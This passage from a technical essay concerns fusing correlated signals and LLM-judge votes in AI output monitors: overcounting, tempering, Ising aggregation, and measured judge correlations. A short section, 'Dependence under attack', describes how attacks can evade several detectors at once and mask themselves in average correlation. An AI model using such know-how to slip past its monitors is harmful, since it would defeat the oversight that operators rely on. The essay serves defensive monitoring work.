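The dot means that the monitor multiplies each signal's weight by that signal's distance from the midpoint between the two group averages, then adds the results. The correct weights are therefore the inverse covariance matrix times the differences in averages. If every pair of signals has the same correlation r, finding them means solving one equation per signal:

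wᵢ + r × (sum of the other weights) = dᵢ

With n equally good signals, all the differences equal d and all the weights are the same, so the equation becomes w × [1 + (n − 1)r] = d. Assuming independence amounts to setting r to zero, which gives w = d. The sum of the separate weights of evidence is thus too large by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)r

Suppose five signals each put the risk at 71% on their own, at a base rate of 50%. Each contributes 0.9 to the log-odds, so the sum is 4.5 and the score is 98.9%. If the within-class correlation is 0.5, that sum is too large by a factor of 3. The correct total is 1.5, which gives a score of 81.8%.

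The error is worse when risky outputs are rare. With the same readings and a 2% base rate, summing the signals as if they were independent gives a 65% probability of risk, but the correct figure is 8.4%.

By the same formula, five signals with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 separate risky from safe outputs only as well as about 1.67 (5/3) independent signals of the same strength would.

| Number of signals | Overcount at r = 0.1 | Worth in independent signals | Overcount at r = 0.5 | Worth in independent signals |
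|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 times | 1.8 | 1.5 times | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 times | 3.6 | 3 times | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 times | 5.3 | 5.5 times | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10.9 times | 9.2 | 50.5 times | 2.0 |

A group of equally informative signals, each pair with correlation r, is never worth more than 1/r independent signals. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of them provides less information than two independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1, which an operator might dismiss as negligible, means that a score treating ten such signals as independent overstates the evidence by a factor of nearly two.

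### What tempering can repair

Tempering means multiplying the summed evidence by a number below 1. For n equally good signals that all have the same correlation r with each other, multiplying by 1/[1 + (n − 1)r] fully corrects the score. In the five-signal example, this number is one third, which reduces the summed evidence from 4.5 to 1.5.

If r is 0, the factor is 1 and the monitor should add the weights of evidence. If r is 1, the factor is 1/n and the monitor should average them. Partly correlated signals need a factor between 1/n and 1. Kołcz and Yih's *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* covers a related case, in which each word in a document acts as a signal. It links naive Bayes to the logarithmic opinion pool and uses that link to derive a way to normalize for document length.

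The factor should multiply only the evidence, not the base rate. In the 2% example, the starting log-odds are −3.89, and the evidence is 4.5 when summed as if the signals were independent. Multiplying only the evidence by one third gives −3.89 + 1.5 = −2.39, or 8.4%. Multiplying the whole total by one third gives 0.61/3 = 0.20, or 55%, because it also shrinks the starting log-odds, which reflect how rare false answers are.

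A single factor stops working when some signals overlap more than others. Suppose a monitor has three measures of token uncertainty, with correlations of 0.8 between them, and a source check that is independent of all three. All four signals are equally strong, and each reading contributes 0.9 in one direction or the other. The correct rule divides the three token weights by 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 and leaves the source check alone. A tempering factor of 0.54 gives the right answer when all four agree, but not when the source check disagrees with the others:

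| Readings, at a base rate of 50% | Plain sum | Sum × 0.54 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four suggest an error | 97% | 87% | 87% |
| Token measures suggest an error, source check does not | 86% | 72% | 53% |

In the second row, three token measures with nearly the same reading outweigh the source check, even though it provides almost as much evidence as all three together. The operator can fix this by tempering the token measures as a group before adding the source check.

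Signals of unequal strength cause a stranger problem. Take two signals whose averages differ between the groups by 2 and by 1 standard deviations, with a within-class correlation of 0.6. The equations for the weights are

w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 2

0.6w₁ + w₂ = 1

and the solution is w₁ = 2.19 and w₂ = −0.31. The weaker signal's correct weight is negative, even though high values of it are more common on risky outputs.

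This happens because the weaker signal reveals some of the noise in the stronger one. If both signals average 0 on safe outputs, they average 2 and 1 on risky ones. When the stronger signal reads 2, the weaker signal averages 1.2 on safe outputs, because a safe output that scores that high probably has an upward error that both signals share. On risky outputs it averages only 1.0. Given the first reading, a high second reading is therefore mild evidence that the output is safe. In general, the weaker signal adds nothing when r equals the ratio of the smaller difference to the larger, which is 0.5 here, and its weight turns negative when r is higher.

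When the stronger signal reads 2 and the base rate is 50%, the correct rule gives a probability of 85% if the weaker signal reads 2 and 91% if it reads 0. Adding separate weights gives 97% and 82%, which ranks the two outputs in the opposite order. Tempering can't correct this, because multiplying every total by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. The independent sum also has a lower AUROC (0.903) than the stronger signal alone (0.921). With the correct weights, the pair reaches 0.923, so in this case the operator loses little by dropping the weaker signal.

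Correlation can also improve the score. If r rises to 0.9 in the same example, the correct weights become 5.79 and −4.21, and the AUROC rises to 0.973, compared with 0.943 for two independent signals of the same strengths. The monitor uses the second signal mainly to subtract shared noise from the first. However, this requires an accurate estimate of the correlation. If r is really 0.6, those weights give an AUROC of 0.867, well below that of the stronger signal alone. Forcing all weights to be positive protects against this kind of error but gives up some possible accuracy.

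### When the correlation depends on the label

So far, the correlations between signals have been the same on risky and safe outputs. When they differ, the correlation is itself evidence of whether an output is risky, and a sum of separate weights leaves that evidence out.

Suppose two judges each reject half of all answers, whether those answers are false or true. Neither vote is informative alone. But on false answers the judges agree 90% of the time, perhaps because they share the same misconception, while on true answers they agree only 50% of the time. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and disagreement has a ratio of 0.2. If J₁ and J₂ are 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval, the exact weight of evidence is

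0.59 − 2.20J₁ − 2.20J₂ + 4.39J₁J₂

The last term is a product of two signals. Separate weights on the signals cannot replace it, because the score must be high when both votes are 0 or both are 1, and low when they differ.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, work this out for any number of language model judges that vote 0 or 1. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. For each true label y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

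exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

The number hⱼ controls how readily judge j votes 1, and the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. A positive coupling Wⱼₖ makes it more likely that judges j and k both vote 1, while a negative one makes it less likely. Both h and W can depend on the label. Taking the log of the ratio between the two labels gives

log-odds = constant + Σ ΔhⱼJⱼ + Σ ΔWⱼₖJⱼJₖ

where Δ means the value for label 1 minus the value for label 0, and the constant includes the base rate. If the couplings are the same for both labels, every ΔW is zero, the product terms disappear, and a weighted vote is exact. If the couplings differ, the rule is quadratic. Balasubramanian and colleagues note the parallel with bell-curve signals, for which the exact rule likewise becomes quadratic when the two groups have different covariance matrices.

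Measuring each judge separately can give badly wrong weights, even when a weighted vote is exact. The paper constructs an example with three judges, equal base rates and the same couplings for both labels. Judges 1 and 3 tend to vote 1 together, and judge 2 tends not to vote 1 with them. The weights below follow from the example's probabilities and parameters.

| Judge | Votes 1 when the label is 0 | Votes 1 when the label is 1 | Weight assuming independence | Exact weight |
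|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 28.0% | −3.32 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 38.3% | +3.08 | −2.13 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 25.5% | −4.95 | −6.27 |

If judge 1 votes 0 and the other two vote 1, the independence assumption gives a 96.8% probability that the label is 1. The exact probability is 3.8%, so the assumption reverses the decision.

Judge 2 accounts for much of the difference. When the label is 0, judges 1 and 3 usually vote 1, and judge 2 tends not to vote 1 when they do. Its votes for 1 are therefore rare on those items and, taken alone, look like strong evidence for label 1. Given the other judges' votes, however, a vote of 1 from judge 2 is evidence for label 0.

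This combination of votes occurs on about one item in 400. Across all eight combinations in the example, the error rate is 16.2% for the independence rule and 13.8% for the exact rule. The example shows that correct measurements of each judge can produce a confidently wrong score, but assuming independence raises the overall error rate by only 2.4 percentage points, even with deliberately strong couplings.

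### Why more judges may not help

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that enlarging the panel does not necessarily overcome the problem. In their first theorem, each judge votes 1 exactly half the time under both labels, so no vote is informative alone. However, most of the judges vote the same way, whether 0 or 1, when the label is 1, and they split roughly evenly when it is 0. The independence rule stays at the base rate and always predicts the more common label, while a rule based on how lopsided the vote is has an error rate that approaches zero as the panel grows.

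The second theorem assumes that each judge is better than chance, since no operator would choose judges that are individually useless. In one example that meets its conditions, the two labels are equally common and each judge is right 80% of the time under both. When the label is 0, about 80% of a large panel votes 0. When the label is 1, there is an 85% chance that about 93% of the panel votes 1, and a 15% chance that about 93% votes 0. The independence rule counts a 93% vote for 0 as overwhelming evidence for label 0. The exact rule correctly assigns that vote to label 1, because label 0 produces only about 80% agreement. As the operator adds judges, the independence rule's error rate levels off at 7.6%, while the exact rule's falls to zero.

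These results apply to very large panels with perfectly known probabilities. A monitor with six signals and a few thousand labelled outputs can't estimate how the panel's votes are distributed that precisely. But the theorems do show that adding more judges of the same kind won't necessarily correct the score, no matter how many are added.

A third theorem describes judges who share some hidden influence, such as the difficulty of the question, and vote independently once that influence is fixed. As the panel grows, the log-odds under the independence rule grow roughly in proportion to the number of judges. The exact log-odds settle at a finite value, because more judges reveal the shared influence more precisely but cannot remove it. In one symmetric version of the model, with equal base rates, a very large panel in which 90% vote "risky" should give a probability of 75%, but the independence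 rule gives practically 100%. Both rules still make the same decision in that version, so only the confidence is wrong. In less symmetric versions, the decisions can also differ.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the methods with ten judges, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct. The accuracies are averages over 20 trials.

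| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, couplings depend on label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Both Ising models beat the independence rule by 6 to 10 percentage points. The quadratic model did slightly better on relevance and toxicity. On summaries it was half a point behind, which is within the noise. Summaries had the least training data, about 1,000 items, and the quadratic model must estimate 10 individual tendencies and 45 couplings for each label.

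The gains may be smaller for a monitor with labelled data, because the methods in these tests had no true labels during training. They estimated the labels from the votes, fitted a model to those estimates, and repeated the process. Correlated errors can distort both the estimates of each judge's reliability and the combination of the votes. A developer with labelled outputs can measure each judge's reliability directly, or fit a logistic regression whose weights account for much of the overlap. The researchers also tuned the settings by hand for best performance, and the main comparison measures accuracy rather than calibration.

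*From Many Voices to One* uses hidden factors to separate the quality of an answer from distractions such as its length, which can sway several judges at once. The method reduced aggregation error by up to 25% on public benchmarks. It suits a panel whose members share a known bias, while the Ising couplings better suit particular pairs of judges that behave alike.

### The defence of naive Bayes

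Naive Bayes still has a good reputation as a classifier. *Idiot's Bayes* (Hand and Yu, 2001) reviews the evidence that it can be highly effective even though its independence assumption is typically false. The main explanation is that a classifier only has to choose the more probable label, and it can do that even when its probability estimate is very inaccurate.

*On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) gives an example in which the true probability of a label is 51% and naive Bayes estimates it at 99%. The estimate is far too high, but choosing that label is still the best decision under zero-one loss, where every wrong decision counts as 1 and every right one as 0, regardless of the stated confidence.

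They also analyse a case where signal A is counted twice, signal C is independent of A, and the two labels are equally common. If A alone gives a risk of 70%, the correct rule is to label the output "risky" whenever C alone gives a risk above 30%. Counting A twice lowers that threshold to 15.5%, so the decision is wrong only when C's estimate is between 15.5% and 30%. The two rules disagree on about 10% of all possible pairs of estimates from A and C, mostly where one signal indicates "risky" and the other doesn't.

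In tests on 28 data sets, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to voting records, naive Bayes was more accurate than a standard decision-tree program on 19 and less accurate on 9. Many of the data sets had strong dependence between features, but the average amount of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes compared with the other methods. A developer therefore can't predict whether the decisions will be bad just by finding that the signals are correlated. The other methods date from the 1990s, so the result does not show that naive Bayes would beat a modern classifier.

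Domingos and Pazzani support this by proving that naive Bayes makes the best decision in half of the space of possible true and estimated probabilities. Half is a modest result, since choosing labels at random would also be right half the time. The theorem is useful because it contrasts these decisions with the probability estimates, which are exactly right only in a vanishingly small part of the same space.

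Some of the remaining errors are easy to fix. For certain concepts, such as "at least 8 of these 25 features are present", naive Bayes ranks the examples usefully but puts the boundary in the wrong place. Domingos and Pazzani added a constant to the score, chosen using the training data, which raised accuracy on a mushroom data set from 93.9% to 96.2%. For a monitor, the equivalent is to choose the alarm threshold from labelled outputs instead of assuming 50%.

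### When right decisions are enough

Ignoring correlation is most defensible when a monitor makes one yes-or-no decision, always reads the same signals, and has a threshold tuned on labelled outputs from its own service. If the signals are equally strong and equally correlated, overcounting exaggerates the evidence but doesn't change the order of the outputs, so the tuned threshold gives the same decisions as the correct rule. Both rules also pick the same outputs if the operator sends the highest-scoring 1% to a reviewer. With unequal signals the order can change, so the operator should at least check that the combined score has a higher AUROC than the best single signal.

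A threshold that comes from theory lacks this protection, especially when risky outputs are rare. In the earlier example with five signals and a 2% base rate, the independent sum gave 65% and the correct rule gave 8.4%, so a monitor that used the independent sum and held answers above 50% would wrongly hold the answer. Domingos and Pazzani's example avoids this error because its two figures, 51% and 99%, are on the same side of the boundary.

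A similar problem arises when one kind of error is worse than the other. If releasing a false answer is 19 times as bad as holding a true one, the operator should hold every answer with a risk above 5%. Suppose the base rate is 20% and five signals, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, each lower the log-odds by 0.5. Adding them as if they were independent gives a risk of 2%, so the monitor releases the answer. The correct risk is 9.8%, which is above the threshold, so here the overconfidence produces a missed error instead of a false alarm.

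Escalation also depends on the actual probability. In a two-threshold system like that of Kramár and colleagues, outputs with middling scores go to a larger model. Double counting pushes scores towards 0% and 100%, so fewer of the outputs that most need review reach that model. If the upper threshold is 95%, an answer with a correct score of 81.8% should go to the larger model, but a monitor that calculates 98.9% will block it automatically.

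The number of signals available to a real-time monitor usually changes as its checks finish. Suppose two signals have arrived, each contributing 0.9, with a correlation of 0.5. Their sum is 1.8, but the correct total is 1.2. If three more signals arrive with the same contribution and the same pairwise correlation, the sum rises to 4.5 and the correct total to only 1.5. The sum would now cross an alarm threshold of 3, mostly because more checks had finished. The tempering factor therefore has to fall as signals arrive, from two thirds with two signals to one third with five, or the operator has to tune a separate threshold for each stage.

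## How correlated real signals are

The right tempering factor depends on how much the signals overlap, so an operator has to measure the overlap. Most published measurements cover panels of model judges, whose verdicts overlap heavily even when the models come from different companies. There is much less evidence about signals of different kinds, such as probes and source checks.

### How to measure dependence

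The usual approach compares two judges' mistakes. A researcher scores each judge 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every item it gets right, then calculates the correlation between the two lists of scores. This correlation is called the phi coefficient, φ, and it equals 1 if both judges make exactly the same mistakes.

Judges that are independent within the risky outputs and within the safe outputs can look correlated when a researcher pools the two groups, as with the two detectors described earlier. Pooling usually affects the correlation between the judges' errors less than the correlation between their answers. For example, if two judges are each right 90% of the time in both groups and err independently, their answers have a φ of 0.64 in a balanced pooled set, while their errors have a φ of zero. Pooling can still inflate the φ of errors if both judges make more mistakes in the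 same group, so φ is most useful when calculated within each group.

The average φ over all pairs converts into an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average φ]

Here k is the number of judges. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, and its denominator is the factor by which a plain sum overcounts equally good, equally correlated signals. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the result summarizes lost information and does not predict a majority vote's accuracy.

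Pairwise correlations can miss dependence that appears only among three or more signals. Total correlation measures dependence across the whole set. It is the sum of the signals' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only when the signals are jointly independent. With limited data, even independent signals give an estimate above zero, because chance patterns look like dependence. Researchers therefore repeatedly recalculate the estimate after shuffling each signal's readings separately, which breaks any link between signals but keeps how often each value occurs. If the signals are really dependent, the original estimate should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones.

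### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) has the most detailed measurement of a judge panel. The main task was natural language inference, which is like a source check in that a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and used the majority label from 100 human annotators as the correct answer. AlphaNLI has only two options per item. The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

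On MNLI, each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. The average φ over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, but φ ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli therefore also divided nine by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which is 1 for independent judges and 9 for identical ones. This gave 2.16 effective votes. A fourth test used RewardBench, where the judges pick the better of two chatbot responses.

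| Dataset | Average φ | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be right on about 29 items and all wrong on fewer than one. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

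Some of this overlap must come from items that are hard for everyone. To account for this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. Shuffling lowered the average φ to 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near the observed 0.391. In a simulation where the judges kept their error patterns for each group but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% in reality. However, human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what language models find hard, so shared difficulty may explain more of the overlap than this test suggests.

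Splitting the data by correct label, the most relevant breakdown for log-odds fusion, doesn't remove the dependence. The average φ was 0.466 on items where the first sentence implied the second and 0.482 on contradictions. Neutral items had 2.40 effective votes, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.34.

Faulty labels could also make errors look shared. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

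Choosing models from different companies reduced correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same company had an average φ of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

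Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation can't solve the problem is too strong. It is based on the best stable method closing only 11% of the gap to an independent panel, but the stable methods were fairly simple. A weighting based on the correlations gave mixed results, raising accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowering it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Kohli did not test models with couplings between judges, such as the Ising models with which Balasubramanian and colleagues gained 6 to 10 points on other tasks.

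### Better judges can overlap more

Many of Kohli's judges are now old, and newer ones do not seem more independent. Hossain and colleagues gave 400 RewardBench pairs to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only 1.4 effective votes. Five small open models, each run with two prompts, made ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 on a larger set of pairs, which gives 3.5 effective votes.

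Errors overlapped least between strong and weak judges, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open model. A mixed panel of six frontier and five small models had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while the three frontier models alone reached 93.3%. A majority vote can waste the extra information because it gives a weak judge as much influence as a strong one. A log-odds score could give the weak judges smaller weights.

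### Independence within a prompt

Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*. They treat each combination of a model, instructions and settings as a measuring instrument whose answer can vary from one call to the next. They queried eight instruments 100 times each on 20 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each prompt contained a user's request and a model's response, and the instruments classified the response as safe or unsafe.

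Within a single prompt, the instruments' answers were close to independent. The φ for each pair, averaged over the prompts where both instruments' answers varied, was between −0.10 and 0.15. Total correlation exceeded the permutation baseline at the 5% level on only one prompt in 20, the rate expected by chance. Pooling all 2,000 calls per instrument across the prompts gave φ values as high as 0.69.

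The first result is unsurprising, because each call uses fresh randomness and no instrument receives another's answers. The test could also miss weak dependence, because it spreads 100 calls over 256 possible combinations of eight yes-or-no answers.

More importantly, independence within a prompt is not what the addition rule needs. A given response is either unsafe or not, and repeated calls on it show only how the instruments' answers vary around their usual verdicts. The monitor doesn't know the label, so it has to rely on how the instruments behave across many unsafe responses and many safe ones. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that two instruments flag a particular response. If their answers are independent for each response, then across all risky responses

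P(both flag | R) = P(first flags | R) × P(second flags | R) + Cov(q₁, q₂ | R)

The last term is the covariance of q₁ and q₂ across risky responses. It is positive when the two instruments tend to flag the same responses. The same equation holds for safe responses.

For example, suppose half of all safe responses contain alarming words. Two judges each flag 38% of these and 2% of the other safe responses, and their answers on any given response are independent. Each judge flags 20% of safe responses overall, so under the addition rule 4% would get both flags, but 7.2% do. If each judge also flags 80% of harmful responses, whatever their wording, two flags have a likelihood ratio of 8.8 rather than the 16 given by the addition rule.

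Kohli's estimate for human panels shows the same effect in real data. Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the human annotations, so the labels were independent within each item. The ten labels still amounted to only 5.8 effective votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, because people mislabel some items more often than others.

The pooled φ of 0.69 doesn't measure the required dependence either, because it mixes safe and unsafe responses. Two fairly accurate judges could have a pooled φ almost that high even if their errors were independent.

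Khalaf and colleagues combine answers with a model that sorts prompts into as many as eight hidden types and treats the answers as independent given the label, the prompt's text and its type. The correlations implied by this model were within 4% of the measured ones on average on six of seven tasks, and about 15% too low on the smallest task. This suggests that a monitor could account for much of the overlap between judges by including features of the text in its score.

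### Signals of different kinds

We might expect signals that use different information to overlap less than several judges do. The evidence partly supports this, but few studies measure the overlap directly.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores on answers from three small open models. Among the seven best, three had rank correlations of at least 0.78 with one another, so they ranked the answers in much the same order. The first was the probability of the whole answer, the second adjusted token probabilities for meaning, and the third combined the answer's probability with disagreement between samples. The third counts as a sampling method, but it overlaps with the other two because it also uses the answer's probability. A score based only on contradictions between samples correlated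 weakly with all the others.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports correlations of 0.31 to 0.58 between confidence scores. Like those of Agnimo and colleagues, these correlations are calculated over good and bad answers together, so they can't be compared directly with the correlations between judges' errors.

The experiments by Pawar and colleagues are more relevant to combining signals, because they compare the token uncertainty of sound and hallucinated answers on questions where all the sampled answers agreed. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers fell below the median uncertainty of the sound ones, compared with half of the sound answers by definition. When the samples agree, a token uncertainty below that median therefore has a likelihood ratio for hallucination between 0.42 and 1.12. This is useful evidence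 that the answer is sound on the best dataset, but very slight evidence that it is hallucinated on the worst.

Different signals may also detect different kinds of error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that signals based on a model's wording work best when the model expresses uncertainty and worst on confabulations, which contain no such cue. Signals from internal states did best on confabulations. The two kinds of signal are therefore complementary, but they still violate the independence assumption. Suppose false answers come in two equally common types. One detector fires on 80% of the first type and 10% of the second, and another does the reverse, so each fires on 45% of false answers. Under the addition rule's independence assumption, neither would fire on 30% of false answers, but the actual figure is only 18%. When neither fires, that is therefore stronger evidence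 of a true answer than the sum indicates.

Other errors may escape several kinds of signal at once. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that current detectors are significantly worse at catching hallucinations based on associations the model has learned. The date 1859 for the Suez Canal is probably an error of this kind, because that year is associated with the canal.

The evidence conflicts on how correlated probes and text classifiers are. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that safety probes mostly learn surface wording and that simple classifiers based on short word sequences do about as well. If so, a probe would add little to a classifier that reads the same text. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports AUROC values of 0.88 to 0.93 for probes, and 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, on a test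 where safe and unsafe requests both contained alarming words. On requests from another source, the probes' lead shrank, and at their default threshold they flagged about a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A guard model might raise false alarms on the same requests, but neither paper measures that overlap.

Source checks are the most likely to be independent of the other signals because they use outside information. Agnimo and colleagues ran one such check, AlignScore, on the same answers as their uncertainty scores, but left it out of the correlation analysis. An operator who wants to add a source check at full weight would first have to measure its within-class correlations with the other signals.

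### Dependence under attack

The correlations above describe ordinary test items. An attacker looks for inputs that evade several detectors together, so signals that are nearly independent in normal use may all fail on the same attack. The within-prompt test would not reveal such a shared failure. If an attack made all eight instruments wrongly output "safe" on every call, their outputs would never vary and their total correlation would be zero.

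Average correlation can also be misleading when an attack affects only some judges. In experiments with deliberately introduced failures, Hossain and colleagues found that measured correlation can fall while majority votes become less reliable. A panel of ten judges has 45 pairs. If an attack fools three judges, the three pairs among them become more correlated, but the 21 pairs that combine a fooled judge with an unaffected one become less correlated, which can lower the average. An operator who expects attacks should therefore measure both individual pairs and the average on attack examples, although the results will cover only attacks that someone has already tried.

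## How published systems set their weights

A monitor that adds up its signals needs a weight for each one. Published systems set these weights in six main ways, which differ in how much labelled data they need and how they handle overlap between signals.

| Method | Score | Labelled data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen weights | Σ wᵢ × scoreᵢ | None for the weights | Left to the developer's judgement |
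| Error rates | Σ ln(TPRᵢ/FPRᵢ) for alarms, Σ ln[(1 − TPRᵢ)/(1 − FPRᵢ)] for silences | Risky and safe examples for each detector | Ignored |
| One accuracy figure per judge | Σ ± ln[(c + 1)/(n − c + 1)] | Items with known answers for each judge | Ignored in the weights |
| Joint fitting | b + Σ wᵢsᵢ | Outputs on which every signal has a reading | Linear part corrected |
| Tempering | Prior log-odds + α × Σ evidence | Enough to choose α, or none if it is preset | All evidence shrunk equally |
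| Tuned average | Σ wᵢ × scoreᵢ, with weights that sum to 1 | The user's own graded answers | Handled indirectly by the tuning |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of risky outputs that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it flags. A judge has given n verdicts, of which c were correct.

### Weights chosen by hand

*Sentra-Guard*, the filter for hostile prompts, computes a weighted sum of its three scores, not of their log-odds. A rise in a given score from 0.89 to 0.99 therefore adds the same amount to the total as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the first rise represents about six times as much evidence, measured in log-odds.

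Hand-chosen weights also limit what one signal can do alone. If a module's score runs from 0 to 1, its weight is 0.3 and the blocking threshold is 0.5, the module can't trigger a block by itself even with a score of 1. That may be sensible for a noisy classifier, but not for a module that has matched a prompt to a known attack.

This approach lets a developer start without labelled outputs. A developer who suspects that two signals overlap can also halve both weights. But checking that guess requires labelled outputs, which the developer needs anyway to choose a good threshold.

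### Weights from each detector's error rates

For the moderate detector in the earlier table, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, this method gives a weight of +1.79 for an alarm and −0.81 for silence. The operator has to estimate both rates from counts, and small counts give very uncertain weights. If the detector fired on 12 of 20 risky outputs and 2 of 20 safe ones, the estimated likelihood ratio of an alarm would be 6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 23. With 2,000 outputs in each group, at the same rates, the interval would be 5.2 to 6.9.

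*Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo, 2026) uses this method to separate valid security requirements from hallucinated ones. Four language models drafted requirements for a car factory's logistics system in 24 separate runs. The runs and a group of human analysts produced 183 distinct candidates, of which experts judged 72 valid and 111 hallucinated. Each run counts as a detector that fires on every candidate it produced. Because the label is validity, a higher score means a candidate is more likely to be valid, the reverse of a risk score.

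To keep small counts from producing infinite weights, Perez-Acuna and colleagues add half a count to each rate:

TPR = (valid candidates produced + ½) / (valid candidates + 1)

The formula for the FPR is the same, but uses hallucinated candidates. In the example with 20 outputs in each group, the correction lowers the likelihood ratio of an alarm from 6 to 5. If the detector had never fired on a safe output, the corrected ratio would be 25 instead of infinite.

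They also pool the counts for all runs of the same model, because differences between repeated runs are mostly chance. A vote from a model then gets the weight

ln[TPR × (1 − FPR) / (FPR × (1 − TPR))]

which is the gap between the weight of an alarm and the weight of silence (2.60 for the detector above). Adding only this gap for each vote gives the same ranking as the full rule, since the silence terms add up to the same constant for every candidate. An operator who wanted a probability would have to put that constant and the base rate back.

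Equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.817, and error-rate weights raised it to 0.869. The researchers refitted the weights on 200 random resamples of the candidates and tested them on the candidates each resample left out. The gain averaged 0.050 and was positive in 99% of the resamples. This is good evidence that the weights help on these candidates, which all come from one project and one security standard.

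The method treats every run as independent given the label. Perez-Acuna and colleagues concede that runs of the same model are not independent, and they judge the weights only by the ranking they produce. The resulting scores would make poor probabilities. Their figures for the best configuration, which used Llama 3.1 405B, imply that a typical run produced about 43% of the valid candidates and 3.6% of the hallucinated ones. One vote from such a run adds 2.49 to the log-odds. Six such votes from the same model would multiply the odds of validity by about 3 million, which 183 labelled candidates cannot support.

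### One accuracy figure per judge

With few labels, it can help to estimate one number per judge instead of two. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, does this for panels of judges that choose the better of two responses. The paper's "one-coin" model assumes that a judge has the same accuracy whichever response is better, as if one biased coin decided whether each verdict was right. A judge with c correct verdicts out of n gets the weight

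ln[(c + 1)/(n − c + 1)]

added for a vote one way and subtracted for a vote the other way. The two added 1s come from treating every accuracy between 0 and 100% as equally likely before any labels arrive. They pull the weight towards zero, and the pull fades as labels accumulate:

| Correct verdicts | Weight from raw accuracy | One-coin weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| 3 of 3 | Infinite | 1.39 |
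| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 3 of 10 | −0.85 | −0.69 |

In the last row, the judge is wrong more often than right, so the monitor counts its votes in reverse.

A single accuracy figure is reasonable when the two responses appear in random order, but it can mislead when one label is rare. If 2% of a service's outputs are risky, a broken detector that never fires is right 98% of the time. With plenty of labels, its one-coin weight is 3.89, so it subtracts 3.89 from the log-odds of risk for every output, when its correct weight is zero. For rare errors or harms, an operator should estimate TPR and FPR separately.

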